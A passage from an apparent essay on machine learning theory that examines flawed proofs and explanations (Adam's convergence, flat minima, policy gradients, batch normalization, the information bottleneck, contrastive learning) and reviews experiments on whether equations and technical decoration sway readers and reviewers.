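A β2 of 0.1 is far from the recommended 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues also showed that for any fixed settings with β1 < √β2, which includes the usual ones, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the best solution. They also ran Adam with settings of 0.9 and 0.99 on a problem whose gradient is 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and it again went to the wrong end. They thought a similar effect could at least slow real training, where large, informative gradients sometimes come from only a few batches of data.

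Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the three-step problem, the largest v would stay at 8.21, and repeated moves of −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35 would take x down to −1.

The first proof for AMSGrad was also wrong. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, noticed that it replaced a changing multiplier with a larger constant to get an upper bound on a sum. That works only if the terms are positive, since doubling −3 gives −6, which is lower. The same error appears in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers on Adam and its relatives. Tran and Le posted their paper on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues published a revised proof 12 days later. The corrected regret bound includes a factor of 2/(1 − β1) that the original lacked, which is 20 at the usual β1 of 0.9. AMSGrad still converges under the revised proof.

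### When Adam does converge

None of this explained why Adam worked so well in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, extended an answer they had first given in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022). They pointed out that Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing Adam's settings, whereas people who train networks have a fixed problem and can adjust the settings. This order matters in the three-step problem. With the same gradients, raising β2 to 0.5 changes the net move per cycle from +0.68 to −0.04, and raising β2 to 0.9 changes the move to −0.44, so Adam heads for the correct end.

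Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam converges on a broad class of problems, including non-convex ones, if β1 < √β2 and β2 is above a threshold that depends on the problem. It converges to a point where the slope is zero, or to the neighbourhood of such a point when different batches of data have different best weights. This result fits deep learning much better than the 2014 theorem did, though a point with zero slope is not always a minimum.

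Zhang and colleagues' theorem still doesn't obviously cover the usual settings. It requires the gap between β2 and 1 to be at most a constant times 1/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the data. With 1,000 batches, 1/n⁵ is 10⁻¹⁵, but the default β2 of 0.999 leaves a gap of 10⁻³, so it fails the condition unless the constant is enormous. Zhang and colleagues say the fifth power is probably not tight.

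The practical advice they draw from the theory has better support. Smaller batches mean a larger n, so they recommend raising β2 when batches are small. They cite other researchers' experiments on a language model with 1.2 billion weights, in which the best β2 was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more.

Heilman and Mohanty's *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (July 2026) strengthened the case against Adam. Reddi and colleagues had left open whether Adam could fail when β1 is at least √β2, and some of their examples needed very large gradients. Heilman and Mohanty used gradients of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, and proved that for any fixed β1 and β2, some small positive δ makes Adam move to the wrong end of the interval. The result also holds for AdamW and Muon, two related optimisers.

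The proof doesn't specify how large δ can be, but the limit can be calculated from its formulas. At β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the settings used for the language model GPT-3, the large gradient has to lie between 2 and about 2.003, so the average regret is at most about 0.002 per step. At Adam's default settings, the range ends near 2.00005. This failure therefore exists at every setting but is negligible at the ones people use. Rare, very large gradients like those in the earlier experiment do much more harm.

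Heilman and Mohanty also found faults in Zhang and colleagues' proof that Adam diverges when β2 is too small. The functions in that proof have jumps unless a certain constant equals 1. One condition also seems to require β1 < √(1 − β2), which excludes settings such as β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. Heilman and Mohanty suggested a different example that should repair the result. Their criticism does not apply to the convergence theorem.

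### Flat minima and rescaled weights

Correct mathematics can also fail to support the claim people attach to it. A popular explanation of why some networks generalise well to new examples is that they sit in flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In a sharp minimum, the same changes raise it a lot. The argument is that weights in a flat minimum need less precision, so they amount to a simpler description of the data and are less likely to overfit.

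A network that multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, with the loss (w1 × w2 − 1)², has zero loss at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The product of the weights is 1 at both points, so the network makes the same predictions for every input and generalises equally well. But the curvature of the loss in the w2 direction is 2 × w1², which is 2 at the first point and 200 at the second. Adding 0.1 to w2 raises the loss to 0.01 at (1, 1) and to 1 at (10, 0.1).

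In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved that the same trick works for deep networks built from rectifiers, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Any minimum where the loss has some curvature therefore has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily high curvature. They call such minima "observationally equivalent", and the phrase is accurate here because the two networks give the same output for every input.

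Measuring flatness by the size of the low-loss region around a minimum has the opposite problem, because it can rate all of a network's minima as equally flat. In the tiny network, that region is a strip along the curve w1 × w2 = 1, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that the region is infinite for every minimum of a rectifier network with nonzero weights.

They did not deny that the minima found in training tend to be flatter when the network generalises well. They objected that nobody could explain generalisation from this correlation without specifying how to measure flatness and how the weights are scaled. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) drew the same conclusion from the paper.

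Defenders of the idea answered that the rescaled networks are artificial. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples pathological and cites a comparison of more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation, in which measures of sharpness performed best. It also cites training methods that look for flat regions and improve accuracy on several tasks.

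That is good evidence that flatness is a useful signal among the networks that training produces. But rescaling the weights changes flatness without changing generalisation, so flatness in the raw weights can't be what makes a network generalise, although something that usually accompanies it might be. Researchers were still working on the question in 2025, when *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* was released with code for measuring the volume of minima.

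### A policy gradient that is not a gradient

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Designers usually discount rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps later counts as 0.81. The policy gradient theorem gives the change to the policy that increases the expected discounted reward fastest.

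In the policy gradient theorem, γ discounts the rewards that follow each action and also gives the action at step t a weight of γᵗ. Most implementations leave out this weight for a practical reason. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have a weight of about 0.007, and the program would learn almost nothing from it. But the shortened formula is no longer the gradient of the discounted reward, and for several years nobody knew whether it was the gradient of anything else.

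Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the shortened policy gradient formula does not, in general, give a gradient. Their example has two successive decisions and a reward of 1 if both are right. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities of getting the first and second decisions right, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The shortened formula discounts the benefit of improving p1, because the reward arrives a step later, but not the benefit of improving p2.

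If the update were the gradient of some function, like the height of a hill, the rises and falls in that function along any closed path would cancel. Suppose p1 and p2 both start at 0.2.

| Change | Climb according to the update |
|---|---|
| Raise p1 to 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.108 |
| Raise p2 to 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.8 = +0.480 |
| Lower p1 to 0.2 | −0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.432 |
| Lower p2 to 0.2 | −0.6 × 0.2 = −0.120 |

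The path ends where it began, so on any hill the total climb would be zero, but here it is +0.036. The total would be zero if the 0.9 applied to both decisions or to neither.

Nota and Thomas also built a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The program chooses between the same two options, A and B, in every situation, and a single parameter sets how often it chooses A. At the first decision, A earns 2 more than B. At the second, A earns 4 less immediately but 196 more in total. When the discount factor γ is 0, the update adds up only the immediate effects, +2 and −4, and so pushes the program towards B. B is worse by 2 under the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward, and worse by 198 if all rewards count equally. The example shows what the update can do, but researchers normally set γ close to 1, so it does not describe typical training.

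A review of the papers behind eight popular algorithms in a widely used software collection found that only one acknowledged leaving out the weight. Two made false claims about gradients, and another overstated the support for an alternative justification.

Nota and Thomas also give the best defence of the update. They consider the omission valid if authors acknowledge it, and note that few real tasks require discounted rewards. They add that an update can work well without being a gradient. For example, temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate future rewards, is not generally a gradient method, but it provably converges under certain conditions. In October 2026 they corrected some of their mathematical statements and kept the main result. In the revised paper, they say the update can still be a gradient in particular tasks, such as those with a single step.

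### What the errors cost

People who train neural networks kept using Adam after the theorem about it was shown to be false, including for GPT-3 and the DeepSeek models, and in 2025 ICLR gave Kingma and Ba's paper its Test of Time award. The refutation had little effect because few users had relied on the theorem, which supports Lipton and Steinhardt's view that it was decoration.

The error in Adam's convergence proof harmed theorists more than users. Several papers repeated the faulty step, and researchers designed variants such as AdaBound partly to prevent a failure that most users never saw. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the criticism also discouraged people from studying the original algorithm. But the search for the error produced useful advice about β2, which a correct proof in 2014 might not have prompted.

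Work on flat minima caused confusion, though nobody had to withdraw a theorem about them. Two teams could scale the weights differently and rank the same two networks by flatness in opposite orders, without either making an algebra mistake.

In reinforcement learning, policy gradient algorithms stayed popular, and papers that wrongly said the usual update follows the gradient of the discounted reward passed review at top conferences. A reader who believed them would expect the guarantees of following a true gradient, such as settling at a point where no small change to the policy improves the discounted reward, but the usual update has no such general guarantee.

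## Explanations of machine learning methods that failed tests

Few users of Adam relied on its theorem, but many users of batch normalization learned an explanation of why it works. Researchers have since run experiments to test that explanation and two explanations based on information theory.

### Batch normalization and "internal covariate shift"

Networks train on small batches of examples, and each unit in a layer computes one number per example. Batch normalization rescales those numbers within the batch. If a unit gives 1, 1, 5 and 5 for four photographs, their average is 3 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. The network then multiplies the results by γ and adds β, both of which it learns. With γ = 2 and β = 3, it would recover the original numbers.

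Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported that batch normalization let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They based their explanation on covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs between training and use, as when a classifier trained on sharp photographs has to label blurry ones. Inside a network, each layer gets its inputs from earlier layers whose weights change at every training step, so it has to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it.

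Ioffe and Szegedy defined internal covariate shift only in words, and Lipton and Steinhardt complained that the definition was too vague to test. Ioffe and Szegedy did not say which changes count or how to measure them. Batch normalization fixes the average and spread of each unit's values separately, but not the shape of their distribution or how the units vary together. The learned parameters γ and β can then change the average and spread again. If β rises from 0 to 3 during training, the next layer's inputs move by 3, which is a shift under the definition. Ioffe and Szegedy acknowledged that the joint distribution of the normalized values could still change, and wrote only that they "expect" normalized inputs to speed up training.

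In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, using two definitions of the shift. The first defines it as instability in the average and spread of a layer's inputs. If normalization helps by keeping the inputs stable, making them unstable again should remove the benefit. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and added random noise after each normalization layer. The noise had a different average and spread at every training step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than those in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise, and much better than the network without normalization.

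This is strong evidence that the gain does not come from stable inputs. It doesn't show that instability is harmless in networks without normalization, because the same noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

The second definition measures how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. In a network with weights w1 and w2 and loss (w1 × w2 − 1)², the slope at w1 = 1 and w2 = 3 is 12 for w1 and 4 for w2. A step size of 0.05 moves w1 from 1 to 0.4, after which the slope for w2 is only 0.16. But training updates both weights at once, so it moves w2 using the outdated slope of 4. The shift is the difference between the two slopes for w2, 3.84.

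The 2015 explanation of batch normalization was that it helps training by reducing internal covariate shift. Santurkar and colleagues measured this shift as the change in a layer's gradients when the earlier layers are updated, and found that normalization left it about the same or increased it. In a 25-layer linear network, there was almost no shift without normalization. With normalization, a layer's gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

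Santurkar et al. (2018) replaced batch normalization with other ways of rescaling layer inputs, such as dividing by the average absolute value instead of the standard deviation. Networks using these methods trained about as well as networks using batch normalization, although their layer inputs shifted more than those of networks with no normalization.

### The smoother-loss explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that its slope, or gradient, changes less as the weights move. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely take larger steps. Early in training, when they moved the weights along the gradient, the gradient changed almost 100 times more in the ordinary network than in the normalized one.

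Santurkar and colleagues supported this account with theorems about adding one normalization layer while γ and β stay fixed. The main bound on the slope contains the factor γ²/σ², where σ is the spread of a unit's outputs before normalization. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.5 the factor is 4, so the bound may allow a steeper slope than the network had without normalization. The theorem therefore guarantees smoothing only if σ is not too small compared with γ. They reported that σ tends to be large in practice, so their case depends on that measurement as well as on the theorems.

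Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the new explanation in *PyHessian* by measuring the curvature of the loss for whole networks. They found that batch normalization made the loss smoother only in deeper networks. Removing batch normalization from ResNet20, a 20-layer network, made the loss flatter. They pointed out that the theorems cover each layer separately and ignore how layers interact.

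Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic problem in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. In a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands farther away. Training diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

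When Cohen and colleagues trained real networks on all the data at once, the curvature usually rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed there, with or without batch normalization. Two networks with the same step size, one with batch normalization and one without, therefore ended up with about the same curvature. The one with batch normalization still trained faster, so lower curvature along its path can't be the reason.

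Cohen and colleagues also reinterpreted the 2018 measurements. In one experiment with a step size of 0.1, the measure of smoothness stayed near 20 for networks with and without normalization, as predicted by the rule that it settles around 2 divided by the step size. In another, Santurkar and colleagues had measured how the gradient changed over a distance 30 times longer than a training step. When Cohen and colleagues used the actual step length, the difference between the networks disappeared. They acknowledged that the longer measurement might explain why normalized networks can train with larger steps. Most of these experiments used full-batch training, so they don't show what happens with the random batches that people normally use.

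One lemma in the 2018 paper, that batch normalization puts the best weights closer to the starting point, is false. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, gave a counterexample with a single unit and three data points. Their title is too strong, because one counterexample cannot show that normalization never improves a starting point.

Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, wrote that researchers still had no consensus on how batch normalization works, although most favoured explanations based on easier optimisation. In their experiments, batch normalization raised a standard image network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.4% to 86.0%. They tested whether the technique works by changing how many of a network's internal values are zero, and found that this was not a significant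 factor. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) offers another explanation, that normalization limits how complicated a function the network can represent.

In July 2025 the machine learning conference ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award. The award talk, ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's blog post, Ioffe discussed later research for and against the original explanation.

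### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a computer picks one of eight photographs at random, four of cats and four of dogs. Identifying the photograph takes three yes-or-no questions, or 3 bits of information. If a layer's output reveals only whether the animal is a cat, two questions remain, so the output and the photograph share 1 bit, which is enough to label the photograph as cat or dog.

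According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer keeps information about the label and discards the rest. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases. Layers first gain information about the labels quickly, then spend most of training slowly losing information about the inputs. They called this second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches, and wrote that they "believe" it is largely why networks don't overfit. Their networks were tiny, with up to seven hidden layers and only 4,096 possible inputs, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were convinced that the findings were general.

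The information is hard to measure. A network's outputs are precise numbers, so if different inputs give even slightly different outputs, the output identifies the input and the layer has lost no information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore sorted each unit's outputs into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued that the compression came largely from the bins. The 2017 networks used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Suppose a unit receives −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh. The table compares this unit with one that uses a rectifier, whose outputs go into 100 equal bins from 0 to 10, the largest value it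 reaches.

| Weight | Tanh outputs | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.005, ±0.01 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | ±0.46, ±0.76 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 10 | all within 0.0001 of ±1 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

As the weight grows, the measured information in the tanh unit rises and then falls, although the unit's four outputs always differ from one another. The measured information in the rectifier never falls. Saxe and colleagues tested the theory's three main claims on full networks.

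| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks go through a compression phase | Replace tanh with rectifiers | No compression in the rectifier layers |
| Random batches cause compression | Train on all the data at once | Tanh networks compressed about as much |
| Compression makes networks generalise | Compare networks that compress with networks that don't | Some generalised without compressing, and some compressed without generalising |

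They repeated the comparison with larger networks, handwritten digits and a different way of estimating information. Tanh networks compressed again, but rectifier networks did so only in the final layer, which used a different activation function.

In the 2017 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had partly defended their measurements by arguing that mutual information reveals a function's complexity only after a little noise is added. Saxe and colleagues accepted that binning, which acts like added noise, can measure complexity. But the networks contained no bins or noise, so the choice of bins was somewhat arbitrary, and two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Flatness had the same weakness, since rescaling a network's weights can change its flatness without changing the function it computes.

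Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv did not abandon the theory. In slides for a September tutorial, Tishby (2018) still listed the layers' convergence to the theoretical optimum as a main result. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reprints the 2017 paper, which it marks as unpublished, with the two-phase claim intact. A later review that he co-wrote, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), restates the theory but calls the results on compression inconsistent.

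Later tests mostly did not support a general compression phase. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a study that found compression consistently only in the output layer, and a review that considered compression more likely to be absent. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) avoids the problem of infinite information by using networks with noise in every layer. It reports no clear large-scale compression phase, although the first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the loss.

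Saxe and colleagues found support for a narrower idea. When they gave a network inputs with a relevant part and an irrelevant part, its layers did lose information about the irrelevant part. The loss happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase, and the layers' total information about the input could keep rising.

### Mutual information in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. A program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network learns to give similar outputs for versions of the same photograph and different outputs for versions of different photographs.

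*Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), a review, credits Oord, Li and Vinyals with proving that reducing a common contrastive loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between two versions of an input. If the network must pick a version's partner from eight candidates and always succeeds with complete confidence, the versions share at least 3 bits. If it can only guess, the bound is zero. Researchers often took the theorem as an explanation of the method, and said that contrastive learning works by maximising mutual information.

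*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), by Michael Tschannen and colleagues, tests the explanation that mutual information determines how useful a network's outputs are. If it did, networks that preserve equal amounts of it should do equally well on later tasks. The researchers used reversible networks, whose exact input can be recovered from the output, so the mutual information stays at its maximum whatever the weights are. Contrastive training still made their outputs more useful to a simple classifier, and some reversible networks gave outputs that were less useful than the raw pixels. Similarly, an encrypted photograph contains everything in the original, but a simple classifier can't use it.

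They also found that a more flexible estimator of mutual information, which can give a tighter bound, sometimes led to worse outputs. They argued that the design of the network and the estimator matters a great deal, and that older work on placing similar examples close together might offer a better explanation.

The theorem about the lower bound is still true, but a rising lower bound doesn't mean that the quantity it bounds is rising. In the reversible networks, that quantity couldn't rise.

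Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) defended the framework in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*. They rewrote several methods as ways of raising a bound on mutual information, which made the methods simpler and more stable, and their new versions did better at tasks such as classifying images and detecting objects. But they found that success depended critically on how researchers altered the photographs and which other photographs they used for comparison. Two identical copies of a photograph share as much information as possible, yet matching them would teach a network little, so the amount of information alone doesn't explain why some choices work better than others.

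### Useful methods and wrong explanations

LeCun's argument that inventions usually come before the theories that explain them also applies here. Batch normalization and contrastive learning work, and people can use them without waiting for a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues' results are good evidence that an incomplete explanation can help researchers find better methods.

Batch normalization is weaker evidence for this defence. Ioffe and Szegedy cited a finding from the 1990s that networks train faster if their inputs have an average of zero and equal spread. Applying that rule to every layer gives batch normalization, with no need for a theory of covariate shift. Santurkar and colleagues thought the method's success might be "somewhat serendipitous" and recommended a wider search for alternatives. One that they tested trained a network without nonlinear units better than batch normalization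 did. Someone who believed that stable inputs were essential would have had little reason to try it.

Some later authors repeated the explanation as fact. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and proposes a new method to solve it. That paper came before the noise experiment, but similar statements continued long afterwards. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches that without normalization the later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026) gives the reason as "covariance shift", which is a different term. The main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift.

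Papers that cite the refutation can also change its meaning. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as establishing "additional benefits beyond distributional stability", although its main finding was that stability has little to do with the method's success. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) mentions the dispute but calls the two explanations complementary. This is too generous to the older explanation, which predicted that the noise would do harm.

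The mutual information explanation of contrastive learning spread in a similar way. *Multimodal Molecular Pretraining via Modality Blending* (2023) states that contrastive learning "actually maximizes" mutual information, then correctly describes the theorem as being about a lower bound.

A wrong explanation of a method can lead to mistakes when someone redesigns it. Many newer networks normalize values by rescaling them without first subtracting the average. *Bug or Feature²* reports that some common types of unit make a network's weights drift steadily negative, and that subtracting the average happens to suppress this drift. An engineer who thinks normalization only keeps inputs stable wouldn't expect the drift to return when the subtraction is removed.

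## Experiments on how readers respond to equations

An experienced colleague told Lipton that his paper needed more equations, on the assumption that mathematics impresses readers even if they don't examine it. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested a version of that assumption by adding a meaningless equation to summaries of other people's research. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, and suspected that some researchers there used mathematics to make their papers look impressive.

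### One irrelevant equation

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's. They read the abstracts of two real papers, one about how islanders in the Torres Strait share the food they catch and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants. They rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

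Eriksson chose one abstract at random and added a sentence at the end saying that a mathematical model described "sequential effects". The sentence included an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the plain abstract from their rating of the altered one. Because he altered each abstract for half of the readers, any preference for one topic cancels out in the average. For example, if readers rate the criminal record study 10 points higher and the equation adds 5 points, the difference is +15 for people who saw the equation in that study and −5 for people who saw it in the other, which averages to 5.

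The equation raised scores by 4.7 points on average, but the gain depended on the reader's field. The last column, calculated from Eriksson's figures, gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
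| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson had predicted that the equation would impress people from the humanities and social sciences but not people from mathematics and science, which makes the difference more credible than if he had only noticed it afterwards. Readers who had seen more than 100 research reports responded at least as strongly as those who had seen between 10 and 100. He reported no effect among medical graduates, but 16 people are too few to rule out a large one. The data on scientists are compatible with a gain of 2 or 3 points.

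Eriksson thought that readers without mathematical training struggle to criticise mathematics, but noted that he had not tested this explanation. Readers also learned from the added sentence that the researchers had developed a model, which would be extra work, and someone reading only an abstract might reasonably trust the full paper to define its terms. A third version, with the sentence but without the equation, would have shown how much of the gain came from the symbols.

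The study is one reasonably good experiment with one equation, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Its average effect was small compared with the differences between individual readers.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied another kind of technical decoration much more thoroughly than equations. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and some of the explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining another point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some readers were also told that brain scans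 had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate good and bad explanations, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. Experts rated good explanations lower when those explanations included irrelevant neuroscience.

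This effect has largely held up. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, cite Bennett and McLaughlin's combined analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. They also cite several studies showing that the extra length of the explanations did not cause the effect.

Väth and colleagues ran their own preregistered online study with 430 people, well short of the 1,000 they had intended to recruit. Participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones.

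The participants were not very good at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave high marks to explanations that only repeated the result. Ratings also varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations.

A classroom exercise shows how much the choice of example can matter. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each used a scale from −2 to +2 to rate one explanation of the finding about other people's knowledge.

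| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the irrelevant sentence clearly hurt the good explanation and made almost no difference to the bad one. The pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part, and results varied widely between classes. Online participants with a similar level of education responded to this example in much the same way. An experimenter who had tested only this example would have concluded that the allure of neuroscience was a myth. Eriksson's single equation could be just as unrepresentative, and could either overstate or understate the effect of equations in general.

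The evidence that brain images sway readers is weaker than the evidence that written neuroscience does. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that brain images made scientific reasoning seem more convincing. When Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with 197 people, they found "no hint" of an effect, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*. Farah and Hook reviewed the research in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2013) and found little support for the claim that brain images have undue influence. They added that an image that carries information ought to persuade people.

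*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports that adding neuroscience text to explanations raised readers' ratings of them, and that adding a picture as well made no further difference. Visible signs of science therefore do not always impress people. Equations might raise ratings as the text did, because they seem to offer a deeper explanation, or they might make no difference, like the pictures. No experiment has settled which.

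Readers' existing opinions matter too. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the identical study when it didn't. If equations work the same way, they would mostly reassure readers who already agree with the author, which would fit Romer's picture of factions that use mathematics to defend a position. Nobody has tested whether equations have this effect.

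### A chart and a chemical formula

In *Blinded with Science* (2014), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University studied how readers respond to claims about medicines. They ran three experiments, with 61, 56 and 57 participants, according to The Journalist's Resource. In the first, everyone read about a drug that supposedly prevented colds, and half also saw a bar chart. The second tested whether the chart worked only by repeating the information. In the third, everyone read about an anti-inflammatory drug, and half also saw a chemical formula.

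The chart in the first experiment repeated two numbers from the text: 87% of untreated people fell ill, compared with 47% of treated people. Among readers who saw the chart, 97% believed that the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who didn't, according to a passage that the blogger Doug Mataconis quotes. With about 30 people in each group, that gap amounts to only about nine people. Tal and Wansink thought that charts and formulas persuade because people associate them with science, and reported a stronger effect among people with more faith in science.

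A drug that cuts illness from 87% to 47% does work, however, so a reader who understands the numbers should believe in it. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart had simply helped people understand the numbers. In their four replications, with 623 participants across two online platforms, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to improve understanding, though probably only slightly.

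FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Dragicevic and Jansen's replication as the only attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure. They focused on the chart, so the evidence on the formula, the closest thing in the study to an equation, still comes from 57 people.

In a 2016 blog post, Wansink praised a visiting student for persistently searching the data from a failed study until she had publishable results. Other researchers then examined his papers and found many errors. In September 2018 Cornell announced that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and he resigned. Journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. None of this shows what happened in the chart study, whose lead author was Tal. The failed replications, which predate Cornell's announcement, are a better reason to disbelieve the study's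 result.

### Experiments with referees

Few participants in these experiments had ever refereed a paper, and they judged texts about a paragraph long. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds or removes equations in papers judged by economists or machine learning reviewers. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments on peer review at journals, conferences and funding agencies. Several altered manuscripts, for example by changing the results or planting errors, but none of the alterations described in the review tested whether added mathematics makes reviewers more favorable. The review excludes conference proceedings and working papers, where machine learning researchers often publish.

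The closest evidence from machine learning concerns padding in peer reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of NeurIPS 2022 submissions and lengthened them without adding substance, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections or pasting in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They asked 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers, who supervise reviewers, to rate either the short or the long version of one review.

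The long versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The effect was largest, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, when people rated whether the review covered everything it should. Unlike Eriksson's readers, these people were specialists, and the padding still swayed them. But they were judging reviews, where repetition might suggest that the writer had read the paper carefully, and a referee has different reasons to be suspicious of an unnecessary theorem.

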